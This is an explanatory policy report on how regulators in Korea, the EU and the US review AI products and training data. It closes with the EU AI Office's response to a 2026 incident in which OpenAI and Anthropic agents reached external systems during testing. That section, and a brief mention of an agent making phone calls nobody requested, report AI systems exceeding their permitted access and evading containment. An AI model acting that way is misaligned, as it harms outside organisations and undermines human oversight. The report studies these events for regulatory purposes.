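By September 2025 the commission had guided 15 services through the review. Seven of them had launched and passed follow-up checks, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025). By May 2026 it had decided 20 cases, or about one every seven weeks since the pilot began.

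Between March and November 2026 the commission inspected six launched services, on paper and on site. They included Naver's personalised search, a face-payment system from the finance company Viva Republica, and a Meta tool that uses facial recognition to spot advertisements impersonating celebrities. Park Gwang-ha (2026), in *Privacy commission checks safeguards at services that passed prior review*, reports that all six had carried out the main measures they had agreed to. During the inspection one company cut the time it kept key personal data by more than 75%, which its original plan had not required. Someone had raised a concern about the service while it was running, and the review gave the commission a way to deal with it.

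A perfect score is still limited evidence that the scheme works, because companies that volunteer for a review are likely to be careful and the commission was evaluating its own scheme. It also chose which services to inspect, taking into account how many users they had and whether they were operating.

The commission asked six companies reviewed since September 2025 about the process, and all six said it had reduced their legal uncertainty. The feedback also included a concern that launch dates can slip when the commission asks a company to consider an alternative that involves a major change. The commission's response is to examine the main issues earlier in the process. In the 2025 round, many companies asked the commission to publish more anonymised precedents, so that others could learn from an answer without applying for their own.

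The more serious weakness is that some companies don't use the review. Only two of the 20 decisions by May 2026 concerned foreign companies. DeepSeek, whose app caused the commission a lot of trouble in early 2025, launched in Korea without talking to it first. The public record of the "AI for All" programme doesn't mention the review either, which is harder to explain because Kakao and SK Telecom, two of the companies leading the programme's consortia, have both used it for earlier products. The commission also runs a help desk that can direct public bodies to the review (PIPC).

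A company that skips the review runs less risk in Korea than in Italy. The Korean commission wants the power to order a halt before it has established a violation. A bill introduced in February 2026 would grant this, but it was still in committee in July, as Bang Eun-ju (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea. Without that power, the commission depends heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate before and after launch.

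### Permission to train on data collected for something else

The disputes over X in Ireland and Meta in Brazil were about a company reusing posts that people had written for other purposes. Korea has decided to settle such questions in advance. On 20 August 2026 its National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let companies train AI on personal data they already hold lawfully, if the commission approves first. The change takes effect on 9 March 2027.

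Until now a company in this position needed fresh consent or some other legal basis, or had to remove or disguise identifying details. Developers complained that altering the details ruins some data. A self-driving system has to learn from how pedestrians move and where they look, and it can learn little from blurred figures. Some firms avoided the problem through Korea's regulatory sandbox, which suspends particular rules for a trial, but those approvals last only two to four years, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

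BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a briefing by a Korean law firm, sets out three requirements, all of which a company must meet:

1. Disguised or anonymous data would make the AI difficult to develop.
2. The company processes the data in a secure environment or adds equivalent safeguards.
3. The project serves the public interest, protects people or benefits society, and the risk of unjustified harm to anyone is clearly low.

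The commission's English summary presents the first requirement and the public interest as alternatives. BKL's article-by-article analysis is stricter and is the safer guide. For projects with sensitive data or large effects on people, the company must also submit a risk assessment before the commission decides.

The commission then chooses which privacy rules to lift for that project. A parliamentary committee added this requirement so that an approval would not suspend all of them at once. The commission can attach conditions, and it must publish who applied, what it examined and a summary of any risk assessment. If the company breaks a condition, won approval with false statements or fails to start within six months without good reason, the commission must stop the processing altogether.

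It is not yet certain how quickly the commission will decide. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a guide that lawyers at Dentons Lee wrote before the vote, gives 30 days for a normal application and 15 for technology that is the same as, or very similar to, something already approved. BKL confirms a simplified route for similar cases but gives no number of days, and the act leaves the details to a decree. The commission published its draft on 23 November and is taking comments until 4 January 2027, according to Lee Kyung-tae (2026) in Newspim. The draft would require companies to put a named person in charge and to destroy the data once they no longer need it (Park Jin-young, 2026, in Segye Ilbo).

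A 30-day limit would give the commission half the time it aims to take for a voluntary review, to answer what looks like a harder question. It has to predict whether training will harm people whose data the company holds, most of whom will never know about the application. Before it decides, its staff must inspect the company and assess the risks. The commission has finished about one voluntary review every seven weeks so far, so if many companies apply, it will need more staff or much simpler cases to meet the limit.

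The prior adequacy review is voluntary, so a company can launch a chatbot without one, but from March a company that relies on the amendment's new exemption without an approval is breaking the law. The amendment covers improvements to existing services as well as new models, so it will matter for chatbots already in use. It does not cover collecting new data or passing data to another company, which BKL warns need a separate legal basis.

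### Supervised trials under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead uses what it calls regulatory sandboxes. A developer and a national authority agree on a written plan, and the developer then builds, trains or tests its system under the authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The trial can involve real users. The authority can suspend the trial if it reveals a serious risk that the developer can't reduce. At the end the authority writes a report, which the developer can use as evidence that the system complies with the act.

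The AI Act, like Korea's review, offers protection in return. A developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the act for what happens in the trial. If the data protection authority also took part, the developer faces no GDPR fines either. The developer still has to compensate anyone it harms.

In the column *AI should move forward while proving its safety* (2026), Korean patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu explains why that last rule matters. In May, the Korean government let developers film unconscious patients in trauma units for a sandbox trial and get consent afterwards. The same day, it allowed delivery robots to use unblurred street video. Kwon points out that the patients and pedestrians had never applied to take part. He wants a trial's limits on access and rules for stopping to be proven as thoroughly as the technology itself.

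The act originally gave every EU country until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027. Some countries started earlier, including Spain, which set up a trial programme by decree in November 2023 and chose 12 high-risk systems for its first round in 2025.

A sandbox can't do much about a chatbot that a company plans to release nationwide next month, because under the act an authority may take three months to answer an application, and the trial comes after that. The scheme fits specialised products with long development times, such as software that sorts job applications or a ministry's benefits assistant. It could also help with agents, because a trial in which a few thousand volunteers booked real appointments would have exposed the kind of unrequested phone calls that made Pickle notorious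 in Korea.

National sandboxes are also a poor legal fit for the largest chatbots. The Commission proposed in 2025 that the AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and be able to run a sandbox for them from 2028. The office examines the underlying models separately.

### When the product changes after approval

The main features of the three procedures are as follows.

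| | Prior consultation (GDPR) | Prior adequacy review (Korea) | Sandbox (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company, if it finds that a high risk remains | The company, by choice | The company, by choice; the authority selects |
| Time limit | 8 weeks, plus 6, plus pauses | 60 days intended | 3 months to answer an application, then the trial |
| Effect | Advice, or a ban; no protection for the company | No penalty if the company follows the plan | No fines if the company follows the plan and guidance |
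| Cases | Rare | 20 decisions by May 2026 | 12 systems in Spain's first round |
| If the service changes | The company must reassess the risk, and consult again if it is high | Checks after launch; a new review is up to the company | New assessment if a high-risk system changes substantially |

All three are weakest in the last row, because companies replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year and add features in between. An approval covers one version, and within months people are using another. The GDPR requires a company to review its impact assessment when the risk changes, but the company again decides whether it has changed. An assessment of Grok as a text chatbot would not have protected the people whose photographs it later altered to make them appear undressed.

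Requiring a full new review after each update would not work either. At Kakao's pace, a company could complete four or five reviews a year, one after another, and the Korean commission has so far completed about eight a year for the whole country. The shorter route in the Korean amendment is more realistic. If the 15-day limit is kept, a company that changes little would get a quick answer, and the commission's staff could spend their time on the changes that matter.

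Kwon advises companies to settle, when they first apply, which kinds of changes to the model or data will require another review. A regulator could list these changes in its approval. For Naver's AI Tab, the obvious entries would be a new source of personal data, such as a user's emails, and the ability to buy things on the user's behalf.

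## Do advisory opinions and no-action letters give faster answers?

A company that is unsure about the law may only need a regulator to answer one legal question, such as whether it can train a model on people's public posts, rather than examine its whole product. An advisory opinion is a regulator's published reading of the law on a question put to it, meant for everyone in the same position. In a no-action letter, an agency tells one company that it doesn't plan to act against a particular product, provided the facts are as the company described them.

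The European Data Protection Board issues opinions under Article 64(2) of the GDPR. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending, has issued no-action letters, including two to a company that uses AI to decide on loans.

| | Advisory opinion (EU board) | No-action letter (CFPB) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A national data protection authority, the board's chair or the European Commission | A company, about its own product |
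| What they must disclose | The questions and the reasons for asking them | How the product works, its risks, and later its results |
| Time limit | 8 weeks once the file is complete, plus 6 if the matter is complex | None for a first answer in the 2025 policy |
| Whom it binds | Nobody directly, but national authorities must take "utmost account" of it | Nobody in 2017; from 2019 the CFPB stood behind its letters, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue |
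| How it ends | A later opinion or a court ruling replaces it | It expires, the CFPB withdraws it, or the product changes too much |

The EU opinion has more force than the table suggests. If a national authority ignores it, another authority can take the matter to the board for a binding decision.

An opinion from a single agency is easier to undo. In 2020 the CFPB published one that, according to the law firm WBK, explained how lenders could set up credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and what their written plans had to contain. The bureau withdrew it in June 2026, saying it wanted to remove potentially confusing language before its lending rules changed (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*).

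### Meta's pause in Europe

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its large language model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The commission raised several concerns, and in mid-June Meta paused the plan without being ordered to. On 4 September, the day its court case against X ended, the commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, because national authorities had no common position on how the GDPR applies to AI models.

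The chair and the commission agreed on 13 September that the file was complete, which started the time limit. The chair used the six-week extension. The EDPB answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), 95 days after that agreement and three days before the deadline. Meta began training on 27 May 2025.

The pause therefore lasted almost 50 weeks, and the formal procedure took less than a third of that time. About 12 weeks passed before the commission asked its questions, 15 while it waited for the answer, and 23 between the answer and the start of training.

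### What the board settled

The commission first asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, which would put the finished model outside the GDPR. The board answered no, because a model's parameters can retain information about people that someone may be able to extract. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the chance of this is insignificant, whether someone attacks the model or just asks it ordinary questions. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can't pass this test. For other models, each authority has to judge the company's evidence case by case.

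Two more questions concerned legitimate interest, the GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a good reason and people's rights do not outweigh it. The board confirmed that a company can rely on this ground both to train a model and to run one. The company must name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs that much personal data, and weigh the effects on people, including whether they could reasonably expect this use. The board listed safeguards that could change the outcome in the company's favor, such as a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, or an opt-out that requires no reason, but it didn't say how many are enough.

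The last question was what happens to a model after unlawful training. The board said an authority can order the company to delete the data or, if proportionate, the model itself. If the model still contains personal data, whether the company can keep running it depends on the case, and another company that adopts the model should check how its developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't affect its later use. This answer would have helped in the dispute over Grok's training, but the Irish commission had already settled with X.

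The opinion did not analyse several rules that are important for social media posts. One is the GDPR's ban on using data about a person's health, religion, politics or sexuality unless a narrow exception applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Millions of public posts are bound to include sensitive data. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public, but the court requires evidence that they intended this. An authority could therefore accept the whole opinion and still find that training on Facebook posts breaks the ban.

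Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that organisations had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions but were only "partway there". The procedure also gave outsiders little chance to comment. The board's secretariat said in a presentation that public consultation is complex during this kind of procedure and impossible afterwards, because the opinion is final (EDPB, 2025).

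### What Meta changed

Meta revised its plan after the opinion, and the Irish commission made further recommendations after hearing from the other European authorities. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the results:

- Meta sent notices to all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer to react.
- It made its objection form simpler, put it in the apps, and kept it open for more than a year.
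- It told users how to switch all their published posts to private, which keeps them out of training.
- It removed identifying details, and filtered both the training data and the model's output.
- It updated its impact assessment and its reasons for relying on legitimate interest.

The commission also required a report on how well these measures work, due in October 2025.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article presents this as a success for regulation without sanctions and says that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. That seems generous. The safeguards are much better, but Meta still trains on adults' public posts unless they object, so anyone who overlooked the notice is included.

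Meta never received formal approval for its AI training. Barczentewicz's *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* took the Irish Data Protection Commission's statement to imply that the commission did not object, but noted that other authorities and courts might disagree. Hamburg's authority sent Meta a hearing letter, which can lead to an order, but went no further. Four days before the training began, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Even with an advisory opinion, a regulator's apparent consent and a year of preparation, Meta's plan still depended on that ruling.

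LinkedIn, the next company, had an easier time than Meta. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn told the commission in March 2025 that it wanted to start training its own models on members' data in early November. The commission found risks in the plan and recommended changes, but this time it had the board's criteria to work from. LinkedIn had also allowed eight months for the discussion, while Meta had allowed about three.

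### Upstart's letter from the CFPB

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other traits. Until this year, the CFPB's rules also covered lenders whose models never saw applicants' race but rejected applicants of one race more often. Such a lender needed a good business reason for using the model, and there had to be no fairer alternative that would serve it as well. A lender whose model used hundreds of variables could not easily know in advance whether it met these conditions.

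On 14 September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, a company whose model decides for partner banks who gets a loan and at what interest rate. The model uses applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit records. The CFPB (2017) told Upstart that staff had "no present intention" of recommending action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

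The promise lasted three years and covered only the model Upstart had described, for one type of loan. Staff could withdraw it at any time, for any reason. It did not interpret the law or bind courts or other agencies. If the facts Upstart had supplied were materially wrong, the letter lapsed automatically and staff could pursue the company for past conduct. In return, Upstart followed a confidential compliance plan and sent the bureau information about the model every quarter.

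After 22 months, the CFPB published some of the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Upstart (2020) reported a larger increase in approvals, 44%, for 2019.

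All these figures came from Upstart, and the bureau did not replicate the first set. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, to approximate how other lenders decide. The results may well be right, but the bureau relied on Upstart to measure its own product.

A model can also improve access for every group and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose the traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model raises both rates by 25%, it approves 50 and 25, and the gap grows from 20 to 25. Upstart reported that its tests showed no disparities that required further analysis under its plan. After nonprofit groups objected to its use of educational data, Upstart agreed to an independent monitor. According to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the monitor found "statistically and practically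 significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The monitor ended its work after it and Upstart could not agree on how to test whether the model complied with the law. A disparity alone does not prove a violation, and no regulator has ruled on this one.

### How the arrangement ended

The bureau replaced the first letter with a stronger one on 30 November 2020. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) describes it as a commitment that the bureau itself would take no action over discrimination, or over unfair and deceptive practices, while the letter was in force. The new letter was to last 36 months, and Upstart had to report significant changes to the model before making them.

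On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add a large number of new variables. The bureau needed time to study them, and Upstart asked to give up the letter rather than wait. The bureau ended it on 8 June, 56 days after the notice. Upstart said that it had to keep its risk models accurate while the economy was changing quickly, and that the bureau was already moving away from arrangements with individual companies.

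The conflict was predictable because Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in the six years to 2020, an average of one every eight months. At that rate, a 36-month letter would have had to cover four or five versions.

When the CFPB announced the end of Upstart's no-action letter, it said the company's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. From that day, Upstart could change its model without the bureau's review. Upstart promised to keep testing every update for fairness, but the bureau lost its right to advance notice just as the model was about to change substantially.

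### What is left of the American programme

The CFPB has revised its policy on no-action letters almost every time its leadership has changed. The first version, from 2016, took 16 months to finalise. Banks complained that it would do little to reduce uncertainty (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing 'No-Action' Letter Policy*, 2016). The bureau expected one to three usable requests a year, and in nearly three years it issued only one letter, to Upstart.

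The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) made the bureau's promises firmer. The letters now came from the agency instead of its staff, and no longer contained a clause allowing withdrawal at any time for any reason. The bureau's innovation office issued ten letters or similar orders in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). In September 2022, under a new director, the bureau let the policy expire because it had not led to innovation that helped consumers.

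A stricter version appeared in January 2025. Four months later, after another change of leadership, the CFPB withdrew it and 66 other documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. But in late November 2026, the only applications the CFPB was inviting on its innovation page were for trials of new consumer disclosures.

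The bureau has since removed the legal doubt that led Upstart to ask. On 22 April 2026 it issued a rule stating that the credit act does not cover unintended disparities, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. The rule gave lenders a general answer more than eight years after the first letter. It came from a change in how the agency reads the act, and what the bureau had learned about Upstart's model seems to have played little part.

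### Utah's agreements

Utah has the closest thing to a no-action letter designed for AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state eases enforcement of its own rules while a company tests a product. The terms can include compensation for users, limits on fines, and time to correct a breach before the state acts.

The office signed its first agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. If the app has conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold, the company has 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. A second agreement covers Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

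The third has caused a dispute. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, without a doctor deciding each case, if a licensed professional first prescribed the drug. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature, according to the terms published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). OPEN MINDS's *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signature to October 2025. The state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, so by that account more than two months of the term had already passed.

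On 20 April, 104 days after the announcement, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that the board was best placed to assess it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). State officials answered within a day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but patients had begun using the service before the board members objected. The parties to the agreement were the AI office, the state's professional licensing division and Doctronic. Requiring few people to agree lets an office approve a pilot quickly, but it may also mean that the office hears the best objections late.

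Utah's legislature amended the law in 2026, and companies can now also apply for a "joint interpretation agreement", which is listed in the same section as mitigation agreements. The name suggests an agreed reading of the rules rather than leniency in applying them, which would make it more like an advisory opinion for one company.

### Where the time goes

Advisory opinions and no-action letters can shorten the time a company and a regulator spend in doubt, but neither changes a service that people are already using. Meta stopped in June 2024 because the Irish commission had raised objections, and the opinion came six months later.

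The board's opinion came quickly once someone asked for it. It took 104 days from request to answer, while Italy took 583 days to get from its urgent order against ChatGPT to a final decision. But ChatGPT had been open to the public for 644 days before anyone put the questions to the board, though any national authority could have done so. If one had asked in April 2023, when the board set up its ChatGPT taskforce, the deadlines would have required an answer by about August, five months before Italy's Garante charged OpenAI, partly over the legal basis for training. The authorities knew less about language models then, so the opinion would probably have been vaguer, but it would still have given companies some idea of what to prepare.

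The record on no-action letters is weaker. Upstart's first letter expired in September 2020, and the bureau had to extend it to 1 December to finish the renewal, although it had three years of quarterly reports on the company. Under its 2025 policy, the bureau promised to decide on changes to an approved product within 30 days of a complete application. The policy lasted only four months, too short to show whether the bureau could meet that deadline. Letters would also lapse automatically if the product changed so much that it no longer fitted its description. This protects consumers from an outdated letter, but a company whose chatbot runs on a model that the developer replaces several times a year would be applying for amendments almost continuously.

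The US Securities and Exchange Commission has answered scores of requests for no-action letters a year for decades, which shows that an agency can issue them in quantity. Many of these letters concern a single transaction or shareholder vote, where the facts don't change. The closest AI equivalents are products that do one narrow thing, such as Doctronic's prescription renewals. No letter could usefully describe a general-purpose chatbot that a whole country uses for homework, tax questions and medical worries. For these chatbots, an advisory opinion on a question they all share, such as training data, works better.

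### Do they favour the companies that ask?

The CFPB argued against its old programme in the 2025 policy. Other lenders had models similar to Upstart's, but Upstart became a market leader after it received its letter, and some outsiders took the letter as confirmation that the model was legal. Sixteen days after the second letter, Upstart's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, with the company valued at $1.88 billion. This doesn't prove that the letter caused Upstart's success, because a company with a better model would also have grown and been more confident about asking for a letter.

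Payactiv, which lets workers draw their pay early, was the only company of its type to get an approval from the bureau. The bureau then found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to suggest an endorsement. Payactiv gave up the approval in June 2022, after the bureau warned that it might cancel it.

Consumer groups had raised a more basic objection when the bureau loosened its rules. They argued that a firm promise to one company could change how the law applies without the public process that a new rule requires. The bureau replied that an agency always chooses which cases to bring, and that a letter records such a choice without changing the law. The bureau's legal argument is sound, but a company that knows the main regulator won't act for three years is still in a different position from its competitors.

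Defenders of the letters reply that legal uncertainty hurts small newcomers most, because investors and partner banks stay away until someone clears it up. Any company could apply, and the bureau published both the letter and the application, so competitors could learn from them. The ICBA (2022), which represents community banks, supported the programme and reported its end as a loss of protection for companies testing new products.

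With its 2025 policy, the bureau tried to satisfy the critics. It would publish each application, take comments for 60 days, invite the applicant's competitors to apply, and never approve a topic for only one firm. Recipients could not advertise their letters. These conditions would have made the programme fairer but slower. A company with a new idea would have had to show it to its competitors before getting an answer, and few companies would have accepted that in return for a two-year promise.

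Korea's promise not to penalise companies that follow a reviewed plan also benefits only those that apply. Publishing more anonymised precedents, as companies there have asked, would be a cheaper remedy than the CFPB's. The first applicant would still get its answer before other companies, but only by a few weeks.

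## How quickly can regulators act on the developers of frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office oversees these companies. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after its first serious case had arisen.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required all developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about these duties. It still regards such talks as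 a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The official text of those powers is online as the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. The office would normally use them in this order:

1. Request for information (Article 91). The office can demand any documents or answers it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request sets its own deadline.
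2. Evaluation (Article 92). If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
3. Measures (Article 93). The Commission can require a developer to meet its basic duties, or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious.
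4. Restriction, withdrawal or recall (also Article 93). The Commission can limit the supply of the model in the EU or have it taken off the market.
5. Fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also be liable for a misleading answer, a refusal to give access or failure to carry out a measure.

None of these articles gives a number of days for any step. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the European Commission's procedural rules, requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The office itself has almost no deadlines, though the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a normal limit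 of ten years.

The office does not have to follow the sequence strictly, because it can restrict a model without evaluating it first. Its power to require compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mostly about documents and representatives, but not the duties on systemic risk in Article 55. To make a developer strengthen the containment around its tests, the office would therefore have to evaluate the model first or threaten to restrict it.

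When the Commission evaluates a model, the procedural rules allow it to ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also have the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors did. To save time, the Commission can appoint experts from a standing list or from its scientific panel of 60 independent specialists without a new selection round.

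The same rules let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order these measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and evidence that at first sight points to a breach. It can then keep a model off the market, a power close to the one Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023.

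Nobody has tested this power to order interim measures yet, and a developer could challenge it. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and an order that takes a company's main product off the market is arguably more than a detailed arrangement. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by granting the power in the law itself.

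The size of the European Commission's AI Office will also affect its speed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people in late July. The office was then recruiting about 40 more technologists, lawyers and operations staff, with applications due by 8 September, Forkast reported. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

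According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the American nonprofit METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight. METR tests what AI models can do.

### The first case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached external systems during testing, and Anthropic then found that its Claude models had done the same.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
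|---|---|
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts all its cyber evaluations |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 29 August to 1 September | First information requests, by differing accounts |
| 11 September | The Commission publicly mentions recalling models |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
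| By 14 October | Information requests go to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open that month |
| 6 December | No proceedings announced; the Commission is still assessing the replies |

Accounts of the first requests differ. Forkast dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September. Mills describes a single batch sent to more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two batches, one with questions about copyright for more than 30 companies and one with questions about security for selected developers of the most advanced models. These developers had to explain how they protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after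 release.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been in that group. Virkkunen said the requests had not gone to every developer because the office was already in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Commission would not say whether the two companies had received one. If they had not, the developers at the centre of the incidents got formal questions later than others because they were already talking to the office.

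The Commission's language was tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

On 14 October Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) dates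 those requests to 14 October, though they may have gone out a little earlier, since Virkkunen spoke of them as already sent.

The latest report is Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, from 6 December. People who spoke to Bloomberg said proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

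The office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It could not have sent them in the first week or two, because its powers did not yet exist. The rest of the delay came from its decision to ask for voluntary documents first. Italy's data protection authority went from its first questions to an order against DeepSeek in two days, but it could work from public evidence, whereas only OpenAI and Anthropic have the records of their tests. Still, a regulator does not need evidence to ask a question. A formal request in the first week of August would have taken the office little effort, and it would have made a misleading answer punishable from the start.

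Opening proceedings is a step towards a fine and would not change either company's models. The Commission can demand access or measures without first opening them. More than 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the office had announced no binding step on how either developer tests its models.

### Does the act cover a model still in research?

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue, as several lawyers did in October, that the AI Act did not apply to their tests. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes any research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. According to the act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the exclusion exists because the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and it covers commercial product development as well as academic research.

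According to Faisal, Commission officials think the research exemption no longer protects the developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as EU users of a platform it has broken into.

This reading is hard to find in the text. Article 2(8) depends on the stage a model has reached and does not mention consequences. It has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data, which neither company meant to do. The article also requires research to respect other EU law, so the laws on hacking and personal data still apply, but the AI Office does not enforce them.

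The Commission has a better argument, which Pistillo (2025) makes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Article 55 and the EU's code of practice require the developer of a covered model to assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, including its development before release. Once a company sells a model in the EU, the Commission can therefore ask how the company handled risks during development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described something similar, a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

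The answer may also differ by model. According to Faisal, the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, which Stan calls the company's flagship. The exemption for testing before release does not fit a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it. It is harder to say whether the exemption covers the unreleased model.

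Pistillo also examines the stage between testing and sale, when a company may use a model internally, for example to write code or help build the next model, without ever releasing it. He argues that the act covers this use, because it defines "putting into service" to include supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". It would not cover a model used only for scientific research, or the testing that comes before internal use. But he calls the matter an open question. The act applies "putting into service" to AI systems, not to models on their own, and a company whose researchers all work in San Francisco could deny that any use took place in the Union.

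Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If the EU AI Act applies only from release, the AI Office has no authority over a model during those months, and California's law, which expressly covers internal use, reaches further than the EU's.

The companies could also argue that a fine for the July incidents would punish them under a provision that did not yet apply. The incidents happened after the duties began but before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. The Commission could answer that weak containment is a continuing breach, if it can show that the weakness lasted beyond that date. Any of these arguments could end up in court, and Luxembourg's case against Amazon was in court for nearly five years.

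### How soon developers must report an incident

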